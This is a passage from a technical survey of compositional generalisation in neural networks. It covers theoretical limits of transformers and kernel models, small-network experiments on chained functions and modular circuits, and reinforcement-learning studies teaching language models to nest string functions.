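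Scale cannot replace connected training tasks. Redhardt and colleagues proved that without them, different teachers can produce the same outputs on every training task but different outputs on the test, so a student of any size cannot identify its teacher from the training data. Making a few modules very common in training did not hurt generalisation, but making some very rare did. A network can easily memorise a rare module's few appearances without learning anything general about it.

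Successful networks also encoded which modules the current task used. A linear probe on the third layer recovered this task code even when the description given to the network hid it.

| Description of the task | Task code read from the description | Task code read from the third layer | Performance on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| code scrambled by a neural network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
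| worked examples only | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Networks that received the code directly but failed to generalise tended to lose it in their deeper layers. In four image generators, results from the same kind of probe correlated with success on prompts such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt. These are only correlations, and the experiment that Vegner and colleagues describe shows that a network may not use what a probe finds.

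In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of training data separately from its diversity and found that diversity drives generalisation. Training on more combinations pushed image models towards representations in which each concept contributes a separate component and the components add up. They proved that this structure allows perfect generalisation from few combinations. Their conclusion largely agrees with that of Redhardt and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict, because Redhardt and colleagues scaled their data by adding distinct tasks. More examples of the same pairings would not have supplied the missing links between modules.

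Architecture can partly substitute for diverse data. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) considers functions of the form $\chi[\psi_1(x_1)+\psi_2(x_2)]$ and a network that processes the two inputs in separate blocks before combining them. When the target was a Gaussian, $e^{-(x_1^2+x_2^2)}$ in its simplest form, each block learned a quadratic curve, which is the correct component function, and the network could generalise far outside its training range. A language model's designers don't know the right blocks in advance, so they need to know whether data alone can produce similar components.

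### What a fixed representation can support

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, study kernel models, in which the input representation stays fixed and training only adjusts how features contribute to the output. These models approximate networks whose internal features hardly change during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that two inputs have similar representations to the extent that they share components.

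Suppose a model predicts the price of a meal from features for the starter, the main course and the exact pair, and it learns that soup with pie costs 8, soup with fish costs 10 and salad with pie costs 9. Training never used the feature for salad with fish, so the model can only predict that price by adding a value for salad to a value for fish. If it has learned the separate prices, it correctly predicts $9 + 10 - 8 = 11$. The same method fails when the task is to tell whether exactly one of two switches is on. The known cases are 0 for neither switch and 1 for either alone, so adding gives 2 for both switches, but the right answer is 0.

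Lippl and Stachenfeld prove a general version of this. On a new combination, the model can only add up values for the components and smaller combinations that appeared in training. Even when a task fits this rule, the model's predictions can be wrong. In the menu example, training may store part of each price in the feature for the exact pair, which doesn't help predict the price of any other pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. With all three kinds of feature treated equally, the solution with the smallest weights predicts about 5.9 instead of 11. They found that the theory also captured the behaviour of deep image networks on similar tasks.

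An additive model can sometimes pass a test that seems to require chaining. Suppose it scores the word and its case separately. "Fast" with "antonym" raises the score for the word *slow*, and "capitalise" raises the score for a capital letter. The model then answers "Slow" without passing "slow" from one step to the next. Asking for the first letter of the antonym is a better test, because the answer, "s", depends on the output of the first step. A model that had never seen this combination could not find the letter by adding a score for antonyms to a score for single letters. It would need to learn a new internal feature, which the kernel theory does not cover.

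### Substitution and the coverage principle

*The Coverage Principle* (Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives a different limit, for networks that change their features but rely on pattern matching. Two input fragments count as equivalent if they led to the same results in every context where training showed both. Under this principle, such a network can reliably generalise only to inputs that can be made from training examples by swapping equivalent fragments.

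For instance, "fast" and "rapid" both have the antonym "slow". If the training examples for both words include capitalising the antonym ("Slow") and writing it twice ("slow slow"), they provide evidence that "fast, antonym" and "rapid, antonym" are interchangeable. A network also trained to give "s" as the first letter of the antonym of "rapid" can then give the same answer for "fast". If "fast" were the only word in training whose antonym was "slow", there would be no equivalent word to substitute.

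This requires a lot of overlapping evidence. Chang and colleagues found that the training data needed for a two-step task grows at least with the square of the number of tokens, and that a model with 20 times as many parameters needed no less. Scale did help in the previous experiments, but on a different kind of task. Redhardt's networks learned smooth functions that combine by adding weights, while Chang's had to discover that two arbitrary pairs of symbols share a hidden intermediate result. Chaining arbitrary lookups seems much harder to learn than blending smooth functions.

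The principle also concerns new data for a fixed task. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from running known operations in a new sequence, which raises further questions about where each operation appeared in training.

### How much one forward pass can compose

Even with perfect training, a network may lack the capacity to compose two functions in one pass. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) consider a prompt that lists two functions, such as each person's manager ($f$) and each manager's office ($g$). The network must then say where person $x$'s manager works, which is $g(f(x))$.

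Consider a transformer with a single layer. The position that must answer does not yet know who the manager is, so it cannot look for that manager's office. It has to gather enough information about the whole list of offices to cover every possibility. Specifying a function from $n$ items to $n$ items takes about $n\log_2 n$ bits. A layer with $H$ heads, each delivering $d$ numbers of $p$ bits, can bring in only about $H(d+1)p$. If

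$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n,$$

the layer must get some questions wrong. With 8 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side is 8,320. A thousand people and a thousand offices need about 9,966 bits, so this layer is too small. But with 96 heads and 128 numbers per head, the limit only applies at around 14,000 entries.

A second layer removes this obstacle. If each entry of a list occupies one token, the first layer can find the manager's name and add it to the residual stream, and the second can use it to look up the office. Each lookup then transfers only a name. The problem returns for longer chains. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* that, for any fixed number of layers $L$, a model whose tokens attend only to earlier tokens, as in most language models, must become much wider as the input grows to compose $L$ functions.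 Adding one layer makes the same task exponentially easier.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, showed that certain lookups with $k$ steps can be done in only about $\log k$ layers. The network combines neighbouring steps in parallel, so that eight steps become four double steps, then two, then one. Such a network may never represent every intermediate result in turn, so an experimenter who looks for them one after another could miss real composition.

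Written intermediate steps change the bounds because each new token starts another forward pass. Once the model has written the manager's name, the next pass can search for that name directly, and one layer may be enough for each lookup. A model with a fixed number of layers can therefore carry out longer chains by writing more tokens. However, Peng and colleagues also proved that a single layer needs more written steps as the functions grow relative to its capacity.

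Writing out intermediate results also makes reuse easier. Each layer runs once per pass, so a network with one copy of an operation can run it before a later layer but not after. A model that must sometimes double a word and then take its first letter, and sometimes do the reverse, needs one of the operations at two depths to do both in one pass. If it writes out the intermediate result, the next pass runs the same layers from the start, so one copy of each operation is enough for either order. Two copies of an operation in a network are therefore weak evidence against modularity, since chaining in a single pass may require them.

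The bounds apply most directly when the functions are in the prompt. A fact such as the antonym of "fast" is usually stored in the weights, so the network need not gather it from thousands of tokens. The theorems do not rule out a language model computing "slow" and then "Slow" in one pass.

### Short programs or a very large table

None of these results predicts what gradient descent will find in a large language model. Two broader arguments are attempts to predict this from observations of trained networks.

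Some interpretability researchers argue that deep learning is a practical form of program synthesis, a search for simple programs that explain the data. They define a program as a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which operates on few inputs. Sharing pieces makes a program shorter. For example, a task might start with one of 100 words and apply two operations in sequence, each chosen from the same ten, where every operation turns one of the words into another. A table of every case has 10,000 entries. A program that stores the result of each operation on each word needs 1,000, plus a way to run operations in sequence. If training favours short solutions, it should favour ones that reuse and chain operations.

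The clearest example is a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, so that the count returns to 0 after 112. Power and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained on such arithmetic first memorise their examples and only much later, often suddenly, learn to solve new ones. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the transformer adds numbers by placing them on circles and combining their angles with trigonometric identities. Image classifiers are a more realistic example, because their edge detectors contribute to detectors for wheels, faces and buildings. Supporters also note that the same network can memorise randomly labelled images but generalise well when the labels are real, which suggests that it finds a compact rule when there is one.

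Critics reply that such clean examples are rare, and supporters answer that researchers may be looking at the wrong level. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor running video games, and disabling individual transistors revealed little about how it processed information, although it was certainly running a program. The supporters' answer is a fair reply to the claim that messy networks contain no programs, but it also makes their hypothesis harder to refute. Supporters acknowledge two larger gaps. They have no precise definition of a program in a space of continuous weights, where one mechanism can change gradually into another, and they cannot fully explain how gradient descent would find short programs efficiently. In the addition example, a penalty on large weights pushed the network towards the general solution, but it is unclear how widely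 that explanation applies.

On the rival view, a language model is something like an enormous lookup table of shallow circuits. The circuits can combine and correct one another's errors, and superposition lets the network store far more of them than it has neurons. Another shallow process selects among them, using features of the problem that it can compute quickly and in parallel. Proponents think this fits how language models often try one strategy after another, without using the details of what went wrong to build a complicated new plan.

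Such a table could be very large. *Circuits in Superposition* describes how to compress many small networks into one big network, as long as only a few of them need to run in any one pass. The number that fit grows roughly with the number of weights, so doubling the big network's width, which roughly quadruples its weights, would let it hold about four times as many small networks. This construction shows that a table of circuits is possible, but it doesn't show that training produces one.

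One objection to the lookup-table view is that shallow circuits can be perfectly general. The circuit for modular addition, for example, fits in a one-layer transformer. Another is that many simple steps can add up to a very different kind of reasoning, as may also happen in people. Defenders respond that a written token carries only around ten bits, which limits how much information one step can pass to the next. But later steps can also use internal vectors from earlier positions, which carry much more information, although it can only move up through a limited number of layers before the model has to output a token.

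Both views allow for parts that combine, but they differ on how general each part is and how the network chooses between parts. Teaching a model an invented operation in a few combinations would help distinguish the views. If the model has general machinery for running operations in sequence, the new operation should soon work with most of the others it has learned. If it has a table of narrower circuits, the operation should work only in combinations that resemble the training examples. Disabling a part should affect every task that needs its operation if the first view is right, but only a group of similar cases if the second is.

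Testing for selection requires a task whose second step depends on the result of the first. For example, a prompt could ask for the antonym of "fast", capitalised if it has fewer than six letters and shortened to its first letter otherwise. The correct answer is "Slow". An experimenter could then replace the network's internal representation of "slow" with its representation of "sluggish". The network should answer "s" if it chooses the second operation based on the intermediate result, but "Sluggish" if it chose both operations from the prompt.

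## Small networks trained on composition tasks

Researchers can invent a set of operations and train a small network from scratch on some of their combinations, so they know for certain which combinations are new to it. They also know which intermediate results a modular solution would compute. The simplest experiments use short strings of letters, numbers or colours. Others use agents in grid worlds or, like Christensen and colleagues, a synthetic programming language.

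### Chains of lookup tables

In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues trained transformers on chains of invented functions. Most of the functions were lookup tables that replace each symbol with a different one, for example *a* with *q* and *b* with *d*. Ten such tables can form 100,000 chains of five, but a network that learned the ten tables and how to run them in sequence could handle every chain.

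A *step-by-step* model learns to write out the string after each table, while a *direct* model learns to write only the final string. Ramesh and colleagues found that transformers could generalise from a small amount of training data to exponentially more functions, and that writing out the intermediate strings helped with new chains. When the training chains favoured certain orders, the models failed on some other orders. They concluded that the attention layers select which function to apply and the MLPs apply it. This is selection only in a narrow sense, because the network only has to find the function the prompt names, not determine which one would be useful.

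Pruthi and colleagues repeated the comparison with six tables and strings of six letters. Their transformers had three layers with six attention heads each. For every chain length from two to six, they trained on a random 80% of the chains and tested on the rest. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect. Direct models got 0% right at every length, although they applied the training chains to new strings with 90 to 100% accuracy.

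A chain of lookup tables is equivalent to a single lookup table with one entry for each of the 26 letters. A direct model can therefore learn each training chain as one table without computing intermediate strings, but what it learns this way doesn't help on a new chain. Models with 12 layers and 12 heads showed similar trends, so the failure on new chains is probably not due to too few layers, especially when the chain has only two tables.

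### New chains that compute old functions

The direct models that Ramesh and colleagues trained scored above 0%. Pruthi and colleagues think this is partly because the reported accuracy included training chains, and partly because the chains included a filler function that returns the string unchanged. If every chain has seven places, two for tables and five for fillers, the same two tables in the same order can occupy 21 pairs of places, so 21 chains compute the same thing. If researchers hold back a random fifth of all chains for testing, the chance that a test chain has no equivalent in the training set is about one in 100 trillion. When Pruthi and colleagues added fillers, the accuracy of direct models rose from 0% to nearly 100%.

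Two chains $F$ and $F'$ are composition equivalent if they give the same output for every input under consideration. Chains with fillers are the obvious case, but chains of ordinary functions can be equivalent too. For example, the most frequent letter of "banana" is "a" whether or not the network sorts the letters first. A model that has learned "sort, then take the most frequent letter" can pass a test on the reverse order without combining anything.

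To see how much this matters, Pruthi and colleagues used six string functions, including sorting, keeping only the vowels and shifting each letter forward by one. They measured how often two chains agreed on $N = 1{,}000$ random strings,

$$CE(F,F') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[F(x_s) = F'(x_s)\big],$$

and put chains in the same class if a series of sufficiently similar chains linked them. They then either kept every class entirely in training or entirely in the test, or let each test chain share a class with some training chain. The accuracy of direct models depended on the level of agreement that counted as similar.

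| Agreement that counts as similar | Accuracy with no shared classes | Accuracy with all classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

Removing only near-duplicates, as in the last row, gives 84% accuracy on supposedly new functions. Most of that accuracy disappears with the strictest rule, which also removes chains that agree only occasionally. To test chaining, combinations must therefore compute something new, not just have new sequences of names.

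### Functions in unfamiliar places

Step-by-step models have a different weakness. Pruthi and colleagues use the term module coverage for how well the training set covers the positions and neighbours that each function has in the test. For position $j$ in a chain of length $k$, they compare the share of test chains that have function $i$ there with the share of training chains that do:

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i} P_{\text{test}}(i,j)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{test}}(i,j)}{P_{\text{train}}(i,j)}.$$

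Suppose there are two functions, and each comes first in half of the test chains. If each also comes first in half of the training chains, the first position adds nothing to the sum. If one function comes first in 90% of training chains, the first position adds about 0.51. If one function never comes first in training, the term is infinite. A second measure compares pairs of neighbouring functions in the same way.

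Accuracy fell steadily as $D_{\text{pos}}$ rose, in both step-by-step and direct models. Step-by-step models also did well on chains close to the training length but much worse on chains of other lengths, where the fillers and functions occupied unfamiliar positions. The drop in accuracy was greater when the functions had many equivalences, which encourage shortcuts. It was also greater in models that encode each token's absolute position than in models that encode distances between tokens.

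A model that writes out its intermediate results needs, in principle, only one copy of each operation to apply them in any order, but training can tie an operation to the positions where it usually appeared. The step-by-step models reliably achieved only the weaker kind of systematicity on Hadley's scale, in which familiar parts stay in their usual positions.

### Two layers that learn to copy

Direct models do better when the same chain of internal steps works for every example. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, studied copying. They trained a transformer with two single-head attention layers and no MLPs on sequences of 64 symbols. In each sequence, a segment of 10 to 19 symbols appeared twice, surrounded by random symbols, and the model had to continue the second copy. They tested it on segments of 25 symbols and changed how often each symbol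 occurred.

The network first learned only which symbols were common. After about 2,000 training steps, it abruptly learned to copy, and its accuracy rose on the unfamiliar test as well. An otherwise similar network with one layer never got past the first stage.

Each layer performs one step of the task. Suppose the sequence contains A, B, C and later A, B, so that the next symbol should be C. In the first layer, each position receives information about the symbol before it, so the position of C carries a tag for B. In the second layer, an attention head, which researchers call an induction head, attends from the final B to the position with the matching tag, which is C, and the network outputs C. This works only because the first layer has put the tag in the residual stream in a form that the second can match. Song and colleagues found that this alignment between the two layers' weights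 appeared at the same time as the jump in accuracy.

Whether this happened depended on how varied the training data was. When the repeated segments came from a pool of fewer than 740, the network did not learn the general rule within 20,000 steps, and with a small enough pool it memorised the segments instead.

### One adder for direct and indirect inputs

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, combined this kind of lookup with arithmetic. A typical problem is "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?", whose answer is 36. The network adds modulo 59, and either operand can be a number or one of 12 variables. The transformer has two layers with one attention head each, and a single MLP in the second layer.

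The training data excluded about 30% of the 3,481 possible number pairs in every form, so if 1+3 was missing, "c=1, c+3" was too. Certain variables appeared on only one side of the plus sign in training. The trained network scored 99.4% on the missing pairs and 99.6% on variables in new positions.

In the first layer, each number in an assignment receives a tag for the variable in front of it, much as in copying. The position that must produce the answer also collects the names of the operands. In the second layer, it attends to the numbers with matching tags and passes them to the MLP, which adds them by means of repeating waves, as in the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed. Exoo and colleagues isolated the last part as

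$$W_U\,\mathrm{MLP}_2\big(OV_2(m) + OV_2(n)\big),$$

where $OV_2(m)$ is what the second attention layer passes on about the number $m$, and $W_U$ converts the result into a prediction. This piece alone gave the right answer for 99.94% of all pairs.

The network uses the same adder for direct and indirect inputs. The vector that enters the MLP is almost the same whether the prompt contains 17 or a variable that stands for 17, so the MLP must process both in the same way. The architecture made a shared adder more likely because the network had only one MLP in which to put it, but the numbers could still have reached that MLP in different forms. Csordás and colleagues suspected that this was why their LSTM learned addition twice. An attention head avoids the problem by applying the same matrix to a number wherever it appears in the prompt.

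The order of learning suggests how such a connection can form. The network learned to add plain numbers in roughly the first 5,000 training steps. Its ability to look up variables improved sharply between steps 5,300 and 5,400. The last errors, which mostly involved one variable that received too little attention, disappeared around step 15,000. Exoo and colleagues also analyzed a simplified model that already has the adder and the first layer. They proved that a single step of gradient descent on one-variable problems mainly strengthens the match between a variable and its assigned number. Attending to the right number helps immediately because the adder can already use it, so an existing module can provide the training signal for the routing that feeds it.

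The network still had to see at least a quarter of the number pairs in training to add the rest correctly. It also needed about one problem with two variables for every five with none. The detailed analysis comes mainly from one training run, though a second showed the same jumps in accuracy at different times.

This is clear evidence of reuse and of chaining in a fixed order. The lookup always comes before the addition, and only the numbers or the positions of the variables are new in the test. The experiment therefore does not contradict the failure of direct models on lookup tables, where the order of the operations was new.

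### A circuit for applying rules

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) traced a more general procedure in the kind of network that Lake and Baroni used in 2023. Each prompt defines symbols as colours and gives examples of functions. For example, a prompt might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and include the example that "B S D" produces "pink blue pink". The function S therefore outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again. Given "A S B", the network should answer "blue red blue".

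The transformer has an encoder that processes the whole prompt and a decoder that writes the answer, each with two layers and eight attention heads per layer. Tang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 prompts and tested it on 2,000 with different combinations of colours and functions. It answered 94% of the test prompts correctly.

They worked backwards from the output to find the heads responsible:

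1. In the example of S, the colour "pink" collects the positions of D and S. Comparing them shows that D is the third symbol in "B S D", so "pink" carries the label *third*. In the same way, "blue" in the example carries the label *first*.
2. In the question, B is the third symbol. Another head copies this label to the definition of B, and the next head passes it on to "blue". Through the same route, "red" receives the label *first*.
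3. To begin the answer, a decoder head reads the label on the first colour in the example, which is *third*. The output head then looks for the definition with the same label and writes its colour, "blue". The decoder moves along the example and repeats this to write "red" and "blue".

If this account is correct, swapping the position labels of A and B should make the output head attend to the wrong colour. When Tang and colleagues made the swap, the head's attention moved from "red" to "blue" as predicted, whereas random shuffles of the labels did not have this effect. The answers changed much less than the attention, with accuracy falling only from 94% to 76%, because the edit controls only part of the mechanism. Other heads have similar functions, and removing any single head made little difference.

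Tang and colleagues found no separate module for each function. Linear probes identified the function no better than chance from any of the activations tested. A single procedure extracts the rule from the example and applies it to new arguments, so the same parts handle functions that first appear in the prompt. However, moving the function symbol from the middle to the front, from "A S B" to "S A B", reduced accuracy to chance. Each question also applies only one function, so the task does not test whether the network can use one function's result as another's input. A second network, with three encoder layers and three decoder layers, learned functions with up to five arguments, scored 96% and contained a similar circuit.

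### Sparsity as a cause of modularity

Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, trained transformers with up to six layers on sequences from an artificial grammar, and scored how much each layer's attention depended on a token's place in the grammatical structure. Scores were highest in the early layers of models that predict the next token, and in the last layers of models that fill in missing tokens. But the next-token models' average score fell slightly just as they became better at new combinations. Liu acknowledges that the results are correlations, so they are weak evidence that specialised layers produce the generalisation.

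Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, directly varied sparsity, a possible cause of modularity. They trained a multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ from the same two seven-digit binary numbers. They added a penalty of strength $l$ to the task error, based on the average of $|w|^{\gamma}$ across the weights. The penalty pushes unneeded weights to zero when $\gamma = 1$ and mostly just shrinks them when $\gamma = 2$.

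To find each task's module, Shi and colleagues switched off one weight at a time and kept the quarter of each layer's weights that affected the task most, leaving out any with almost no effect. They also scored how strongly the importance of these weights was concentrated on individual tasks. The median score in the deepest hidden layer was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 with the penalty at $l = 5$ and $\gamma = 1$. The first layer remained much more shared between tasks, and the penalty with $\gamma = 2$ produced larger and less specialised modules. Since they compared 30 networks for each setting and changed only the penalty, the results are good evidence that sparsity can cause specialisation, at least in networks of this kind.

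Keeping only one task's module preserved that task and damaged the others. The damage is weak evidence of modularity, because each task has its own output neurons. The weights leading to the other tasks' outputs don't affect the chosen task, so the selection removes them whether or not the hidden layers are modular.

Shi and colleagues then tried to build $a(a+b)$ from the other modules without further training. In one version, they used the addition module to compute $a+b$, then fed its rounded output, together with $a$, to the multiplication module. In another, separate modules computed $a^2$ and $ab$, and the addition module added the results. At $l = 5$ and $l = 10$, both versions matched or exceeded the original network's accuracy on this task.

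The modules can therefore work on each other's results, which makes them reusable in a strong sense. But the experimenters chose the order and passed the results between modules. The network had also learned $a(a+b)$ as one of its five tasks, so the combination was not new to it. Without the sparsity penalty, the modules were much larger but could still be combined in the same way.

Driscoll and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks on sets of non-language tasks modelled on animal experiments, such as remembering a direction and responding after a delay. They found patterns of activity, which they called shared dynamical motifs, that did the same job in several tasks. For instance, a network used the same ring of stable states in different tasks that required it to remember a direction, with each point on the ring representing one direction. Such a motif runs over many time steps,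 so it is closer to an option than a single addition is. According to Shi and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2026) link modularity in recurrent networks to the demands of the tasks, the network's capacity and the way its connections grow.

### When the whole costs more than its parts

In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024), Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues reported that a new composition was hard to learn, although reusable parts should make it easy. They trained a LLaMA model with 150 million parameters from scratch on a task called PEN, in which each word in a sequence points to the word that starts with its last two letters. The model must follow this path but output only the right-hand neighbour of each word it reaches. Its training also included simpler tasks that covered every operation PEN needs, such as copying a sequence, copying it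 backwards and following the path.

The model learned all the simpler tasks, but it needed about a million examples to learn PEN, roughly ten times as many as for all the simpler tasks combined. Leaving the simpler tasks out of training made no significant difference. Three other composed tasks, including multiplying long numbers, also took more data than relearning their parts would have. By contrast, a search program given the operations as ready-made parts learned PEN from a single example.

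Part of the explanation is that the words on the path in PEN are intermediate results, which the model must not write down. Thomm and colleagues found that a smaller model with 28 million parameters could learn the task from 300,000 examples if they also trained its middle layers to predict the hidden steps. The larger model, trained on the same amount of data without this extra training, scored 0%. Pruthi and colleagues later found that their direct models also failed where models that wrote out each step succeeded.

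A network that learns a composition task slowly may still end up with reusable parts. A model that had learned PEN needed only 25,000 to 50,000 more examples to learn a version in which it also wrote out the path. That is a significant fraction of what a new model needs, but still fewer, and Thomm and colleagues suggest that the learned solution may be partly compositional even if the learning was not. Composition also doesn't always require so much training data. In the later experiment by Exoo and colleagues, the network did reuse its adder on the harder problems once it had learned to find the numbers. The 2024 result is best read as a finding about transformers trained from scratch to answer without writing out their intermediate steps, and it does not measure what models with far more training can do.

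### From small networks to pretrained models

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce reusable parts. It helps if the training set contains many combinations and includes each operation in the positions it will occupy in the test. Training on intermediate results also helps. A large pretrained model may or may not have met these conditions for a given task. Three of the studies also tested pretrained models. In 2024, Thomm and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini descriptions of their composed tasks and worked examples, but the models could not perform the tasks reliably. The other two studies reveal more about how pretrained models reach their answers.

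Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, where several programs often compute the same function in different ways. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning set included other programs for the tested functions, but only slightly when a set of the same size did not. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern. The shortcut found in the small networks therefore seems to affect a pretrained model too, although the programs also differed in ways that the researchers could not control.

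Song and colleagues looked for their copying mechanism in eight pretrained models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. They gave the models examples that sorted objects into sports, plants and animals, but replaced the category names with arbitrary symbols. Disabling the 50 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy much more than disabling 50 random heads. In a related copying test, they could swap the matrices that determine where the heads attend among these induction heads with little loss, but matrices from other heads did not work. The induction heads apparently read information in a common format, which a module needs in order to accept results from several earlier parts.

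With the ordinary category names, the same models hardly needed the induction heads. Song and colleagues suggest that the models relied on memorised facts for the familiar version and combined those facts with the induction heads for the unfamiliar one. Experiments on small networks can show that training can produce a chained procedure, but a pretrained model may contain that procedure and still answer a familiar prompt in another way.

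## Reinforcement learning on composed tasks in language models

Post-training can change which procedure a pretrained model uses for a given prompt. It might also teach the model new procedures, but researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning does this. Sceptics think it mostly makes a model more likely to give answers that it could already produce occasionally. Experiments on composition examine whether a model that can perform two operations separately will learn to perform one on the result of the other, and what it must practise to do so. The models generally write out their reasoning, so each chain of operations can extend over many forward passes.

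### Learning to nest functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 string functions with meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, which turns "tihess" into "tihes". In the first stage, the model saw a function's definition and reasoned its way to the output for a given string. Yuan and colleagues then discarded the wrong responses and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones, a method called rejection fine-tuning. They deleted the definition from the prompt before fine-tuning, so the model had to learn what each name meant.

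In the second stage, the prompts contained only function names, as in func_2(func_16(x)). Each model received a reward of 1 for a correct final string and 0 for anything else. One model was trained on single functions, another on pairs, and a third on both. Yuan and colleagues divided the functions into two groups, used one for this training and tested the models on the other. The models had learned every function in the test but had never been trained to combine those functions.

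The model that practised only single functions got about 90% of single-function problems right, but less than 25% of pairs and almost none of the longer chains. If it had applied each function correctly 90% of the time, independently, it would have got about 81% of pairs right, so poor knowledge of the functions cannot explain the failure. The model that practised pairs scored 64% on new pairs and 27% on chains of three. Accuracy on chains of four, twice the length it had practised, rose from 1% to about 15%.

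These scores still fall quickly as chains get longer. A score of 64% on pairs corresponds to about 80% per function, which would give 51% on chains of three. But some functions double the length of the string, which makes the next step harder, so the errors beyond this estimate need not come from composition.

Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs, repeatedly training the model on its own correct responses. The model scored only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three. Reinforcement learning also uses wrong responses, making them less probable, and keeps generating new responses as the model changes. The comparison is good evidence that training with reward works better than imitating the model's own successes, but it does not cover supervised training on solutions from a better source.

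Reinforcement learning also changed the kinds of errors the model made. On chains of three, more than half the responses before training ignored the nesting, for instance by working out func_7 but leaving out the func_2 around it. Most of the others misread the order. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no response ignored the nesting, and the most common error was a mistake inside a single function. Yuan and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort the responses into these categories.

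Practice with nesting also helped on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 99 from 95, 14 and 18. A model fine-tuned on the basic skills for both Countdown and the string task solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and training on nested pairs as well raised it to 35%, although the reinforcement learning never used Countdown. The best model solved only about 6% of puzzles with four numbers. A model that learned to nest string functions but had not been trained on the Countdown basics failed completely.

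Sceptics often cite pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the advantage from reinforcement learning shrinks as $k$ grows, which suggests that the original model could already solve the same problems, only less often. Yuan and colleagues saw this pattern for single functions and pairs. But on chains of five functions, the advantage grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. This growth is hard to explain if training only reordered answers the model already gave fairly often. The original model may still have had an extremely rare ability to solve these chains, since no limited number of attempts can distinguish such an ability from none.

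### Skills and the routes between them

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, each function usually takes the result of the function nested inside it. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, by Kong and colleagues, separates skills, which transform a string, from routing mechanisms, which determine what a skill receives. In a chain of three steps, one routing mechanism sends the last step only the first result, while another sends it the first and second results joined together. Kong and colleagues combined 24 of the earlier string functions with 10 routing mechanisms.

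Their theory treats a written solution as the result of hidden choices of skill and route. The first theorem gives conditions under which a learner with unlimited data could recover those choices from the solutions alone, except for their names. Different choices must produce different text. For example, someone who follows $2(x+3)=14$ with $x+3=7$ has divided first, while someone who writes $2x+6=14$ has expanded first. Each skill must also appear in combination with different skills. If "translate into a system of equations" always came just before "isolate a variable and substitute", a learner could mistake the two for one long routine. Solutions that translate and then subtract the equations would let the learner distinguish them. The proof needs further technical conditions, for example that no two hidden choices have exactly the same connections.

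Under the second theorem, a solution to a new problem is guaranteed to fit together if training has included every local combination it requires, even if those combinations come from different problems. For example, if a new problem requires substituting an earlier result, $x=2y+1$, into another equation, training must include that kind of connection between a result and a later step, but not the whole problem. This condition resembles Schug and colleagues' requirement that training tasks be connected, but it also covers routes. Both theorems describe solutions as text, and neither implies that a transformer stores skills and routes as separate modules.

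Kong and colleagues also explain why reinforcement learning might separate skills that supervised examples leave tangled. Supervised data often shows one solution per problem, whereas a model that generates its own attempts will vary the steps. If a useful step appears in a share $p$ of attempts, its share among the correct attempts is higher by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{P(\text{correct})},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in success rate between attempts with the step and attempts without it. Suppose 10% of attempts write down an intermediate result, and half of those succeed, compared with 10% of the rest. The step then appears in about 36% of correct attempts, so rewarding them makes it more common. If $p$ is zero, the increase is zero as well, because reward cannot favour a step that the model never tries.

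In their main comparison, Kong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three-step worked solutions and tested it on four-step problems with new combinations, where it scored 4.8%. They then trained two versions of this model with reinforcement learning, each for 300 training steps. The version trained on single skills and routes scored 14.8%, and the version trained on three-step problems scored 42.6%. Since both started from the same model, the difference comes from what they were trained on.

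Kong and colleagues then removed eight functions, and every composition that used them, from the reinforcement learning data. Accuracy fell on problems that needed those functions, even though the model had already met them in supervised training. Adding back compositions that used the missing functions restored much of the lost accuracy. Adding back isolated exercises on the functions helped much less, especially for longer chains. Because the appendix reports a partial recovery from isolated practice, the result is better read as a large difference in degree than as support for the paper's conclusion that only compositions can repair the damage. Putting the isolated exercises into the supervised stage instead had a negligible benefit.

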